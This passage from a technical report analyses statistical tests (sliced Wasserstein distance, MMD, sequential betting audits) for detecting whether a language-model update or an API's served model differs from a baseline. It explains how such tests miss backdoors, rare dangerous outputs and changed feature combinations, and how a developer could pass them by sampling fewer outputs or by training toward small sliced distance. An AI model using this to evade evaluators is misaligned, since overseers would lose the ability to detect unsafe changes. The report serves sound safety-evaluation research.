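Tran and Schreuder also prove that no test with the same false-alarm rate can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate in the worst case, so their test is minimax-optimal. The lower bound comes from a case where one distribution puts half its mass at each of two points and the other puts slightly more than half at the first point. The share of a sample at the first point varies by chance by about 1/√n, so no test can reliably detect a smaller imbalance.

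This optimality has limits that matter to a safety evaluator. The rate applies to SW_p^p, so for p = 2 the smallest detectable SW_2 shrinks only like n^(−1/4). The upper and lower bounds match in n but not in d, because the lower bound falls like d^(−p/2) and the upper bound doesn't fall. Most importantly, the "worst case" is the worst among pairs that are a given sliced distance apart. If two models differ in a dangerous way that barely changes the sliced distance, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the test will detect the difference, or that no other test would do better.

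### Maximum mean discrepancy

The main rival to the sliced distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed into a two-sample test in 2012. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two outputs. If x and x′ are independent outputs from the baseline and y and y′ are independent outputs from the candidate, then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

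The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when each model's outputs resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's outputs. A permutation test works the same way for MMD as for the sliced distance.

The choice of kernel determines which differences MMD measures. The linear kernel ⟨x, y⟩ gives only the squared distance between the two means. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)) can in principle detect any difference, but in practice its sensitivity depends heavily on the scale h, a parameter the sliced distance does not have. In the first example in this report, the baseline has half its outputs at −1 and half at +1, and the candidate has an eighth at −2, three quarters at 0 and an eighth at +2. With h = 1, MMD² between these distributions is 0.148. With h = 10, it is about 0.00000002, and with 5,000 outputs per model, chance differences in the means alone would add about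 250 times that amount.

Tran and Schreuder compared the two approaches at a 5% false-alarm rate, with 200 shuffles and 150 repetitions of each test. They used MMD with linear, Gaussian and Laplace kernels (the Laplace kernel falls off more slowly than the Gaussian at long range). They also included a projected Wasserstein test, which uses half the data to learn a three-dimensional projection that separates the samples.

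| Difference between the samples | Most powerful test | Sliced distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 60 normal coordinates have a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 1 | Projected Wasserstein | Similar to Gaussian and Laplace MMD |
| Points inside a five-dimensional ball or on its surface | Laplace MMD | Well above Gaussian MMD and projected Wasserstein |
| Two of 60 normal coordinates have a mean of 0.6 instead of 0 | Linear MMD | Below all three versions of MMD |

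In a fourth experiment, one sample contained handwritten sixes and the other was a mixture of 85% sixes and 15% nines. The sliced test distinguished the two samples effectively. Of the four experiments, this one most resembles a safety problem, but 15% is a very large share for a dangerous behaviour, and none of the experiments used text.

According to the abstract, the sliced test performs consistently well in all the scenarios considered, but the results for a shifted mean contradict this. The linear kernel does best there because it compares only the means, while the sliced distance also picks up chance differences in the shape of every slice. With 140 points per sample, the shift adds only 0.012 to SW_2², which is already about 0.04 when the two distributions are identical. Adding slices steadily improved the power but took more computing time. An evaluator who expects an update to shift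 the average embedding should also test the means directly, and divide α between the two tests to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

### Model Equality Testing

The most established use of MMD on language models is checking which model an API serves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared completions from an API with completions from the published weights of the model the provider claims to serve. Its kernel is zero for completions of different prompts. For completions of the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions at which both have the same token, so it needs no encoder. For example, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat up" match at two of four positions.

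The resulting MMD is an average over prompts, so two models that swapped their answers to two prompts would look different. Within each prompt, however, it only compares how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the baseline answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while the candidate answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Every position has the same token frequencies in both models, so this MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel cannot separate all distributions, but they chose it because kernels that can do so needed many more samples.

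In their simulations, each test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, an average of ten completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion. The median power was 77.4% across several models and changes, including quantization and watermarking (subtly altering word choice so that software can recognise the text). The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization |
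|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

A power of 6% or 8% is hardly better than guessing when the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The test was more sensitive to fine-tuning, which it detected in Llama-3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

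Many APIs return text instead of tokens, so Gao and colleagues also compared completions character by character. This made the test less powerful, but using more completions compensated for this. For the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, power rose from 30% with 10 completions per prompt to 96% with 50.

They then tested 31 endpoints (specific models at specific providers) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Since a provider could reasonably serve a model at either full or half precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not learn of the results before publication.

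An endpoint flagged as different was not necessarily worse. Larger MMDs tended to go with larger differences in accuracy on a coding benchmark (R² = 0.39), but some endpoints were more accurate than the reference weights. By MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

### Harder tests of the same method

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the audit as the main empirical motivation for this line of research. In later tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, the method's power to detect quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. For larger models, the method did no better than chance when the provider sent only 20% of requests to a substitute model.

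*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, made the problem still harder by allowing for the different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts that honest providers choose. A fair audit should not flag these choices, so the company set every test's threshold high enough to tolerate a range of them. At these thresholds, with 200 requests, an adapted version of the MMD test had zero power to detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of answers. The rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which was designed with such partial substitution in mind, also had zero power.

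The company's own method scores each answer separately by how improbable it is under the claimed model. It adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations above expectation. Across four settings, it detected 10% substitution by the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time. It flagged no honest endpoint more than 6.9% of the time. It failed completely in one case, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model served from the developer's own platform.

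A company ran these tests on its own product, and the method requires the claimed model's weights. The result is still relevant to the sliced distance, which averages over all directions, as MMD averages over all pairs of answers. A small group of unusual answers can disappear in either average, and counting the unusual answers prevents this.

### Why passing the test is not evidence of safety

A p-value above 5% means that chance could plausibly explain the measured distance, not that the models are the same. A 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B would pass Gao and colleagues' test 88% of the time, according to their figures. A developer could make a candidate more likely to pass by collecting fewer outputs.

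Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Almost any update changes the output distribution slightly, so with enough outputs the test will reject almost every candidate, including harmless ones. An evaluator usually cares whether the change is larger than some tolerance ε.

Two kinds of test can assess whether the distance exceeds a tolerance ε, and they start from opposite assumptions. A tolerance test assumes that the distance is at most ε. Rejecting this assumption is evidence of a substantial change, but failing to reject it is not evidence that the change is small. An equivalence test assumes that the distance is at least ε, so rejecting that assumption supports the claim that the models are close. A developer who wants to use closeness to the baseline as part of a safety case needs an equivalence test.

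Shuffling labels doesn't work for either test, because outputs from two slightly different models are not exchangeable. For an equivalence test, the evaluator needs an upper confidence limit on the distance. The error bounds of Tran and Schreuder give one, but it is very loose. For embeddings of length 1 with 5,000 outputs per model and 5,000 slices, the 95% limit is 0.10 above the measured SW_1. This margin is larger than the largest possible SW_1 in 384 dimensions. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about half a million outputs per model and half a million slices. Bootstrap methods, which resample the data to estimate the error, give tighter limits but no guarantee at a fixed sample size.

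### The behavioural-shift audit

Richter and colleagues built a tolerance test for the problem described at the start of this report, in which fine-tuning on ordinary tasks makes a model more toxic. Their test treats evidence as winnings in a game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models' scores differ:

1. Give the same prompt to both models and score the answers, for example for toxicity. Call the baseline's score b and the candidate's b′.
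2. Apply a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores to give higher values to the baseline's scores than to the candidate's. Its outputs always lie strictly between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
4. Report a change if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Otherwise retrain φ with the new scores and continue.

If ε is zero and the two models have the same distribution of scores, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is zero whatever φ has learned, so the bettor's wealth doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is then at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time, which the permutation test doesn't allow. If the models differ and φ learns how, the wealth grows exponentially. For instance, if every round multiplied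 it by 1.05, it would pass 20 times the starting amount after 62 prompts.

The tolerance relies on a distance defined as the largest value of E φ(b) − E φ(b′) that any allowed network φ could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the same guarantee applies. W_1 is defined similarly, with functions whose slope is at most 1 in place of the networks.

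To test the method with ε = 0, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the method detected a change in even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed only hundreds of prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a further check of ten fine-tuned checkpoints, one had a false-alarm rate of 8% and the others had no false alarms. The 8% was two false alarms in 24 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

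The experiment also compared the audit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch of scores. This test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Its false-alarm rate was 8.3% for two of the three models, which is again two runs out of 24, so the experiment is much weaker evidence against repeated testing than the mathematical argument is.

A developer has to choose the tolerance ε, and Richter and colleagues suggest setting it by measuring a change that everyone accepts as harmless. Running Llama 3 with different sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038. With ε set to that value, the audit flagged all five versions fine-tuned on ordinary tasks in every run. As they raised ε towards each version's estimated distance, the detection rate fell, as it should. But at two tolerances above the estimated distance, 3 of 24 runs still flagged one of the versions.

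That distance is hard to estimate. For two of the toxic checkpoints, the estimate kept rising as the network trained on more scores, until the dataset ran out. A tolerance of 0.0038 is therefore meaningful only for the network and amount of data used to estimate it. An evaluator who adopts this approach should use the same network and amount of data to measure both the harmless change and the candidate.

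Each toxicity score is a single number, so the audit does not need slicing. Richter and colleagues note that the network could also take several scores at once, which would let it learn combinations such as high capability together with high willingness to help. This version would have one tolerance for all the behaviours. Setting a tolerance for each behaviour would require separate tests, with a correction for the number of tests. This version would also still miss behaviours that nobody scored. The audit is also not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor does not affect the outputs, so no distance between outputs can reveal it.

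## What one-dimensional projections preserve and what they hide

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution's one-dimensional projections in all directions together determine it, so a sliced Wasserstein distance of zero means that two models have identical output distributions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a small distance, such as 0.001, means similar distributions, and the full Wasserstein distance can still be large.

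### A change in how two features combine

Suppose an evaluator records two features of each output, such as whether it shows dangerous expertise and whether it does what the user asked, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The baseline's outputs are split equally among the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Half of the candidate's outputs are at (1, 1) and half are at (−1, −1). As in the earlier example of capability and willingness, each feature is equally common in the two models, but the candidate's share of outputs with both features is double the baseline's, here 50% compared with 25%.

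To turn the baseline's distribution into the candidate's, we can leave the outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) where they are, but we must move the other half along a side of the square, a distance of 2. The full squared distance W_2² is therefore ½ · 2² = 2.

On a line at angle φ to the first axis, the baseline's outputs project to four points, an outer pair at ±(|cos φ| + |sin φ|) and an inner pair at ±(|cos φ| − |sin φ|). The candidate's outputs all project to the outer pair or all to the inner pair, depending on φ. Half the mass already matches, and the rest moves by the gap between an outer point and its inner neighbour, which is 2 · min(|cos φ|, |sin φ|). The squared distance on the line is therefore

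2 · min(|cos φ|, |sin φ|)².

The squared distance between the projections onto the direction at angle φ is 1 − |cos 2φ|. It is zero along both axes and reaches its maximum of 1 at 45° and 135°, where it is still only half of the full squared distance. Since |cos 2φ| averages 2/π over all directions, SW_2² is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

Suppose these two features are coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional activation vector whose other entries are all zero. W_2² is still 2, but SW_2² falls to about 0.00018. Most of that reduction is the usual effect of dimension, and multiplying SW_2² by 4,096 would reverse that effect. A shift of the mean with the same W_2² would give an SW_2² of 0.00049.

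The loss is far greater if the other 4,094 coordinates vary. Suppose they are independent standard normal variables in both models. W_2² is still 2, because transport can leave these coordinates unchanged. But in a typical slice, each of the two features has a weight of only about 1/64, so variation in the other coordinates hides almost all of the difference, leaving only a slight change in variance. The slice in direction θ has a variance of 1 for the baseline and 1 + 2θ_1θ_2 for the candidate, so the squared distance between the two models' slices is about θ_1²θ_2². The average of θ_1²θ_2² over all directions in d dimensions is 1/(d(d + 2)), which gives an SW_2² of about 0.00000006 for d = 4,096.

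With 5,000 outputs per model, the null level is about 0.0013. A permutation test accounts for that level, but chance differences between the two sample means are enough to make the measured value vary by about 0.000009, 150 times the effect. Using more slices would not reduce this variation.

The full distance would not reveal the change either. Two independent vectors in this space are typically about 90 apart, and the best pairing of two samples from the same model still has a mean squared distance above 7,000. That pairing depends almost entirely on the 4,094 coordinates other than the two features. An evaluator could detect the change with only about a dozen outputs by multiplying the two features together. The product is always +1 for the candidate, while the baseline has a 1 in 4,096 chance of producing +1 twelve times in a row.

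The effect is smaller still when a danger requires three features at once. Suppose the baseline's outputs are spread evenly over all eight corners of a cube, and the candidate's are spread evenly over the four corners where the product of the features is +1. Each feature and each pair of features has the same distribution in both models, but the share of outputs with all three features doubles from 12.5% to 25%. W_2² is again 2. With the other coordinates varying as before, SW_2² is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

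### Bounds from the sliced distance back to the full distance

Projecting two points onto a line never increases the distance between them, so SW_1 is at most the max-sliced distance MSW_1, which is at most W_1. A developer who wants to use a small sliced distance as evidence that two models are close needs an upper bound on W_1 in terms of that distance.

No such inequality can be a simple proportion, even in two dimensions. *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* gives an example. The baseline's points lie on a horizontal line, and their positions along it follow a standard normal distribution. The candidate's points have the same horizontal positions but also vary vertically, with a small standard deviation ε. In the slice at angle φ, the standard deviation is |cos φ| for the baseline and √(cos²φ + ε² sin²φ) for the candidate. The difference is of order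 ε² unless the direction is almost vertical.

For ε = 0.1, W_1 is 0.080 and SW_1 is 0.0081, or about 10% of W_1. For ε = 0.01, W_1 is 0.0080 and SW_1 is 0.00014, or less than 2%. An update that introduces slight variation along a direction where the baseline had none would produce a change like this one. The smaller the variation, the larger the share of the change that averaging over projections removes. For a shift in two dimensions, by contrast, SW_1 is 64% of W_1 whatever the size of the shift.

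The known bounds use a power of the sliced distance. If both distributions lie in a ball of radius R, they have the form

W_1 ≤ C · R^(1−a) · S^a

where S is either SW_1 or MSW_1, and C depends at most on the dimension d. A larger exponent a gives a stronger guarantee when S is small.

Bonnotte proved the first bound for SW_1 in 2013. *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* slightly improved its exponent, which mathematicians had believed was optimal, and proved that no further improvement is possible. Work on MSW_1 began with a 1985 paper by Marjorie Hahn and Eric Todd Quinto. *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance* (Bobkov and Götze, 2024) strengthened Hahn and Quinto's result, and *Nearly Sharp Comparison Results for Sliced and Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Niles-Weed and Shkrob, 2026) proved that the new exponent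 is optimal.

| Distance | Result | Exponent a | a for d = 3 | a for d = 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW_1 | Bonnotte | 1/(d + 1) | 0.25 | 0.0026 |
| SW_1 | *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* | 1/d | 0.33 | 0.0026 |
| MSW_1 | Hahn and Quinto | 2/(d + 3) for odd d, 2/(d + 4) for even d | 0.33 | 0.0052 |
| MSW_1 | Bobkov and Götze | 2/(d + 2) | 0.40 | 0.0052 |

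These bounds have no practical value in the dimensions of typical embeddings. The exact value of the constant C in the optimal bound for SW_1 is unknown, but Noroozi derives a minimum for it from shifted distributions, which is about 2.01 for a shift across the whole ball in 384 dimensions. Even if C equals this minimum, SW_1 would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ to guarantee that W_1 is at most 1 in a ball of radius 1, where W_1 cannot exceed 2.

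The bounds are more informative when there are only a few behaviour scores, but their constants are still large. Bobkov and Götze prove that C = 18 works for MSW_1 in any dimension. With three scores in a ball of radius 1, their bound improves on the obvious limit of 2 only when MSW_1 is below about 0.004.

Embeddings scaled to length 1 always lie in a ball, but activations may have no fixed maximum length. Bobkov and Götze also prove a version that requires only a limit on the average of ‖x‖^p for some p above 1. The exponent becomes 2/(dp/(p − 1) + 2), so for p = 2, where the limit applies to the mean squared length, it is 1/(d + 1). Replacing lines with k-dimensional planes raises the optimal exponent for the average distance to 1/(d − k + 1). For two-dimensional planes in 384 dimensions, this is only an increase from 1/384 to 1/383. The optimal exponents for W_2 and other Wasserstein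 distances of order above 1 are still unknown.

### A star of Gaussian pancakes

The examples that prove these exponents optimal combine blurring with matched moments, where the moments of a distribution are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. The more moments two distributions share, the faster blurring them with noise removes the difference between them. The two earlier sets of eight outputs on a line, one with four at −1 and four at +1 and the other with one at −2, six at 0 and one at +2, have the same first three moments, and W_1 between them is 1. Adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 to both reduces W_1 to about 0.0002. The same noise would leave the distance between two shifted copies of a distribution unchanged.

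Projection can produce this kind of blurring without any added noise. If two distributions differ only along a direction u, any slanted direction mixes that difference with the variation perpendicular to u. Niles-Weed and Shkrob use this effect to build two distributions that are far apart even though every slice of one is close to the matching slice of the other:

1. Choose a direction u and a "pancake", which is a normal distribution with standard deviation r in every direction perpendicular to u and a much smaller standard deviation ρ along u. Let ε = ρ/r be its relative thickness.
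2. Make two stacks of pancakes by moving copies along u by at most about ρ. Choose the positions and weights so that the two stacks have the same first d + 1 moments but are still about ρ apart in W_1.
3. Repeat this for m directions spaced about ε apart, so that they cover the whole sphere. This takes about ε^(−(d−1)) directions.
4. Mix the first stacks from all the directions in equal shares to form one distribution, and the second stacks to form the other.
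5. Choose r small enough that stacks belonging to different directions hardly overlap. Otherwise mass could move cheaply from one stack to another, which would reduce W_1.

The slices are close because the difference between the pair of stacks for a single direction u survives projection onto a direction θ only if θ is nearly parallel to u. If the angle between θ and u is less than about ε, the projected difference is still about ρ. At larger angles, the width of the pancakes blurs the difference to at most about r · ε^(d+2)/β^(d+1), where β is the sine of the angle. In ten dimensions, doubling β therefore reduces this limit by a factor of about 2,000.

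One pair of stacks is enough to make the average over slices small. With r fixed, W_1 is proportional to ε, but only about a fraction ε^(d−1) of directions are close enough to u for the full difference to appear, so SW_1 is of order ε^d. *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* uses essentially this example, with a flat disc in place of the pancake. The max-sliced distance would still detect the difference, because a search over directions could find u.

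That search also fails on the star. Any direction θ is close to only a few of the m directions, and each pair of stacks contains 1/m of the total mass, so the largest one-dimensional distance is about ρ/m. W_1 remains about ρ, because mass in every stack has to move that far. If r is as large as the fifth step allows, ρ/m is of order ρ^(1+d/2). Ignoring constants, two distributions in ten dimensions could have a W_1 distance of 0.1 but a distance of no more than about 0.000001 in any slice.

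Niles-Weed and Shkrob use the pancakes to explain the idea, but their proof uses bounded discs instead, with the centres placed at random to keep the stacks apart. They show that finding the best single direction does not solve the general problem, even with unlimited data and computing power.

### Cases where slicing loses much less

Stronger guarantees are possible when one of the distributions consists of separate points. Niles-Weed and Shkrob consider a distribution Q made up of such points and a distribution P whose mass can all move to the nearest point of Q. They prove that

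W_p(P, Q) ≤ C · √d · K · SW_p(P, Q)

where C is the same for every dimension. To find K, take a location x in P, divide its distance to the nearest point of Q by its distance to each point of Q, and add up the ratios. K is the largest such total, so it never exceeds the number of points in Q.

The corner example meets this condition, with the candidate as Q. A baseline output at (1, −1) is at a distance of 2 from both of the candidate's points, so K is 2. When no other coordinates vary, W_2 is only 1.66 times √d · SW_2, whether the square lies in the plane or in 4,096 dimensions. If only two features vary and they take a few exact values, the difference between the models therefore remains visible after correction for dimension. Once other coordinates vary, Q no longer consists of a few points and the guarantee no longer applies.

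The factor K is almost unavoidable. Niles-Weed and Shkrob compare a uniform distribution on a cube with an evenly spaced grid of N points inside it. Each vector moves to the nearest grid point, which amounts to rounding its coordinates. W_1 is proportional to the grid spacing, which shrinks like N^(−1/d), but SW_1 shrinks almost as fast as 1/N because the projected grid points are spread very evenly along most lines. Rounding activations could therefore move every vector by a noticeable amount and still barely change the sliced distance.

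Two samples of outputs also consist of separate points, but this doesn't give an evaluator a useful guarantee. With 5,000 outputs per model, K could be as large as 5,000, and the best pairing rarely sends every output to its nearest neighbour. An earlier bound by Natalie Doss and colleagues has no such condition, but it multiplies the max-sliced distance by √d · N², which is about 490 million for 5,000 outputs in 384 dimensions.

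### Why most slices look normal

The blurring in the corner example is common in high-dimensional data. A projection is the weighted sum θ_1x_1 + … + θ_dx_d, and each weight is usually small when d is large. As in the central limit theorem, the sum is often close to normal even if the individual coordinates are not. Vladimir Sudakov published a version of this result in 1978, and Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published another in 1984.

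*Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* uses a more recent version that limits the error. After the mean has been subtracted, the error is small if two conditions hold:

- The squared length of a vector is usually close to its average.
- The inner product of two independent vectors is usually small compared with that average.

The vectors then lie near the surface of a sphere, and most pairs are almost perpendicular. Under these conditions, the slices are not only close to normal but also have nearly the same variance in most directions. If m_P and m_Q are the means of the two distributions, and s_P and s_Q are the root-mean-square distances of their vectors from those means, then

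SW_2² ≈ ‖m_P − m_Q‖²/d + (s_P − s_Q)²/d.

The first term is exact, and the second approximates everything else. The sliced distance therefore mainly compares the average embedding and the overall spread. In the corner example, both models' embeddings have a mean of zero and the same overall spread, so the formula gives zero. The formula would also give zero if an update increased the variance along one direction and reduced it by the same amount along another.

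The formula needs no random directions or sorting and takes about n·d operations for n vectors of dimension d. In a test with 10,000 points per sample and 1,000 independent coordinates, it took 0.02 seconds, while an estimate from 5,000 random slices took more than 8 seconds and was less accurate.

*Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* proves that, as the number of dimensions d grows, the error shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/8) if the coordinates are independent and have finite fourth moments. The same rate holds for weakly dependent coordinates, meaning that correlations between coordinates, and between their squares, fade quickly as the coordinates get further apart in the sequence. The rate is slow, since halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many dimensions. The error fell faster in simulations, at rates between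 about d^(−0.35) and d^(−0.7).

Under these conditions, the slices can add little, as an experiment with image generators shows. The researchers trained generators on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, and penalised correlations between the features that the sliced distance compared. The Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) was 15.5 for digits and 24.1 for faces with 10,000 random slices, and 15.7 and 23.7 with the formula. These differences are within the variation between runs, so the generators learned about as well from the means and overall spread as from 10,000 slices.

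Real embeddings often violate the conditions, and the paper acknowledges that weak dependence may not suit real data. For example, embeddings that form distinct clusters violate the conditions because two vectors from the same cluster have a large inner product. Suppose half of a model's outputs are refusals, and their embeddings are about three times as far from the other outputs as from each other. Many slices then have two separate peaks, whose heights show the share of refusals. If the clusters are much closer together, the peaks merge in most slices.

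The approximation can also fail for heavy-tailed data because the vectors' lengths vary too much. If a tenth of the vectors are ten times as long as the rest, a typical slice is a mixture of a narrow normal distribution and a wide one. If another model's vectors have the same mean and overall spread but equal lengths, the formula gives a distance of zero between the two models, even though the difference in shape appears in almost every slice. Slicing handles this kind of tail well because the long vectors are extreme in many directions at once.

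Strong correlations or a few dominant coordinates have a similar effect, because only a few terms in the weighted sum are then important. The attack on image scores described earlier is some evidence that the shape of slices can matter. MIND, which compares whole slices, resisted the attack far better than a score based only on each slice's mean and standard deviation.

An evaluator can check whether this matters for a particular model by computing both the formula and the ordinary sliced distance, then subtracting each measure's own null level. For standard normal vectors and 5,000 outputs per sample, the null level is about 0.0004 for the formula and more than three times that for SW_2². If the results agree, the slices have added little to a comparison of means and overall spread.

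### Do model outputs resemble the worst cases?

The pancake construction, at least, probably does not resemble the outputs of a language model. With ε = 0.5 in 384 dimensions, it needs about 10¹¹⁵ directions, each with its own pair of stacks, and each pair must match in its first 385 moments. An ordinary update is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. Even if one did, a sample of 5,000 outputs could not show it, because almost every stack would be empty.

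Many updates probably also shift the mean, as the narrowly fine-tuned models discussed earlier did, and slicing cannot obscure a shift in this way. In Noroozi's example, a flat disc in three dimensions moves by ε perpendicular to its surface, and SW_1 is exactly half of W_1, however small ε is. By contrast, the flat-disc example in *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* spreads the disc's mass up and down so that the mean and several higher moments stay the same. In three dimensions, SW_1 is then of order ε³, while W_1 is of order ε.

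Training results also suggest that the sliced distance works on ordinary data. In experiments on colour transfer and image generation, Tran and colleagues found that the standard sliced distance often matched or outperformed more complex methods that select informative directions, provided they tuned the learning rate to offset the distance's shrinkage as dimension grows. However, a distance can miss some differences and still guide training well, because it only has to indicate how to improve the model. An evaluator may need to detect one specific change.

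The corner example is a more realistic concern because it needs no elaborate construction. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model so that it complies with chemistry requests framed as fiction and refuses more of the others. The overall rates of compliance, chemistry and fiction can stay the same even though the model has become more dangerous. If the embedding represents these features as a few coordinates among hundreds that vary for other reasons, random slices will barely show the change. None of the studies discussed here measures how often real updates to language models take this form, so an evaluator cannot assume it is rare.

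Both kinds of example become more relevant under deliberate optimisation. If a developer trains a candidate to stay close to the baseline in sliced distance, the training penalises shifts of the mean and changes in overall spread most heavily. It barely penalises changes in how features combine, so any pressure towards unsafe behaviour can produce changes of that kind. Niles-Weed and Shkrob note that Gaussian pancakes are already a popular adversarial construction in learning theory, where researchers use them to build problems that are hard for learning algorithms.

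## How rare a dangerous output can be and still be detected

In the corner example, turning one model's distribution into the other's required moving half of the outputs. Safety evaluators often worry about a much smaller change, where the candidate behaves like the baseline except in one answer in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand, when it does something dangerous.

### A model with a small share of dangerous outputs

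Suppose a share 1 − ε of the candidate's outputs follows the baseline's distribution P, and the remaining share ε follows P_m, which is P moved by a fixed vector m:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εP_m

Statisticians call ε the contamination share. One way to turn P into Q is to leave a share 1 − ε of the mass where it is and move the rest by m. The best coupling costs no more than this, so W_2² ≤ ε‖m‖². The sliced distance satisfies SW_2² ≤ W_2²/d, which gives

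SW_2² ≤ ε‖m‖²/d

For p = 1, this coupling is optimal because its average transport distance, ε‖m‖, equals the distance between the two means, and no coupling can have a smaller average. The same argument on a single slice gives W_1 = ε|⟨θ, m⟩|.

If ε = 0.001, ‖m‖ = 10 and d = 1,024, and the baseline embeddings are standard normal in every coordinate, a sample of 5,000 candidate outputs contains about five dangerous ones. An evaluator who knew the direction of m could pick them out by eye, because they lie ten standard deviations from the centre in that direction, while the most extreme of 5,000 ordinary outputs is usually less than four away.

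A random direction is nearly perpendicular to m, so on a typical slice the dangerous outputs are displaced by only 10/√1,024, or 0.31 standard deviations, which leaves them in the middle of the ordinary outputs. The true W_1 averages about 0.00025 over the slices, while two samples of 5,000 baseline outputs each are about 0.026 apart by chance.

Using p = 2 does not help here. The bound on SW_2² is 0.0001, but the true value is about 0.0000001. On a slice where the two groups overlap, the best plan moves many outputs by tiny amounts instead of moving a few by 0.31, and tiny moves add very little to the total once their distances are squared. Even after multiplying SW_2² by d to correct for dimension, the result is about 400 times smaller than the full W_2², which is about 0.045.

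### The spread of the null

A permutation test may still detect a true distance a hundred times smaller than the null level, because the test accounts for the average chance distance. Detection depends on how widely the chance distance varies around that average, so *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) bases the rejection threshold on the statistic's typical variation.

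An experiment by Bischoff and colleagues illustrates the difference. They drew 10,000 points from each of two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in the first coordinate only. As they increased the number of dimensions to 1,000, the sliced distance between the two distributions became hard to distinguish from the distance between two samples of the same one. In 1,000 dimensions, the shift adds 0.001 to SW_2², which is about 0.0007 by chance even when the distributions are identical. But this chance value has a standard deviation of only about 0.00001 when we average over all directions, so a permutation test should detect the shift easily, even though the raw distances look similar.

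Rare outputs are harder to detect. On one slice, the chance value of W_1 has a standard deviation of about 0.009. Averaging over 1,000 slices reduces this to about 0.0004, and averaging over all directions to about 0.00024. The standard deviation cannot fall further because every slice projects the same 10,000 vectors, so a small chance difference between the two samples' means affects all the slices together.

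The measured SW_1 rises by only about 0.000001, even though the true distance is 0.00025. On each slice, the chance gap between the two cumulative distribution functions is about as likely to oppose the real gap as to reinforce it, so most of the real gap cancels out of the average. The rise is less than a hundredth of the measured distance's standard deviation, which is 0.00024. The same calculation for SW_2² gives the same ratio.

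With 5,000 outputs per model, dangerous outputs would have to make up about 2.2% of the candidate's sample, or roughly 110 outputs, for the sliced test to detect them 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. To detect a share of 0.1% equally often, the evaluator would need about 2.3 million outputs from each model, including about 2,300 dangerous ones from the candidate.

These figures assume that the embeddings vary equally in all 1,024 dimensions. If the embeddings varied in only 20 dimensions, and m lay within those 20, the dangerous outputs would be shifted by 2.2 standard deviations on a typical slice instead of 0.31, and the test would be much more sensitive.

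### Would the full distance reveal them?

If the evaluator knew both distributions exactly, the full distance W_1 would show the change much more clearly, because it is 0.01, 40 times the sliced value.

That advantage disappears when the distance is computed from samples, as it did in the corner example once other coordinates varied. Two independent baseline vectors have an average squared distance of 2d, or 2,048. Pairing two samples of 5,000 as closely as possible lowers this average somewhat, but it stays above 1,700. The five dangerous outputs add at most 0.1 to it.

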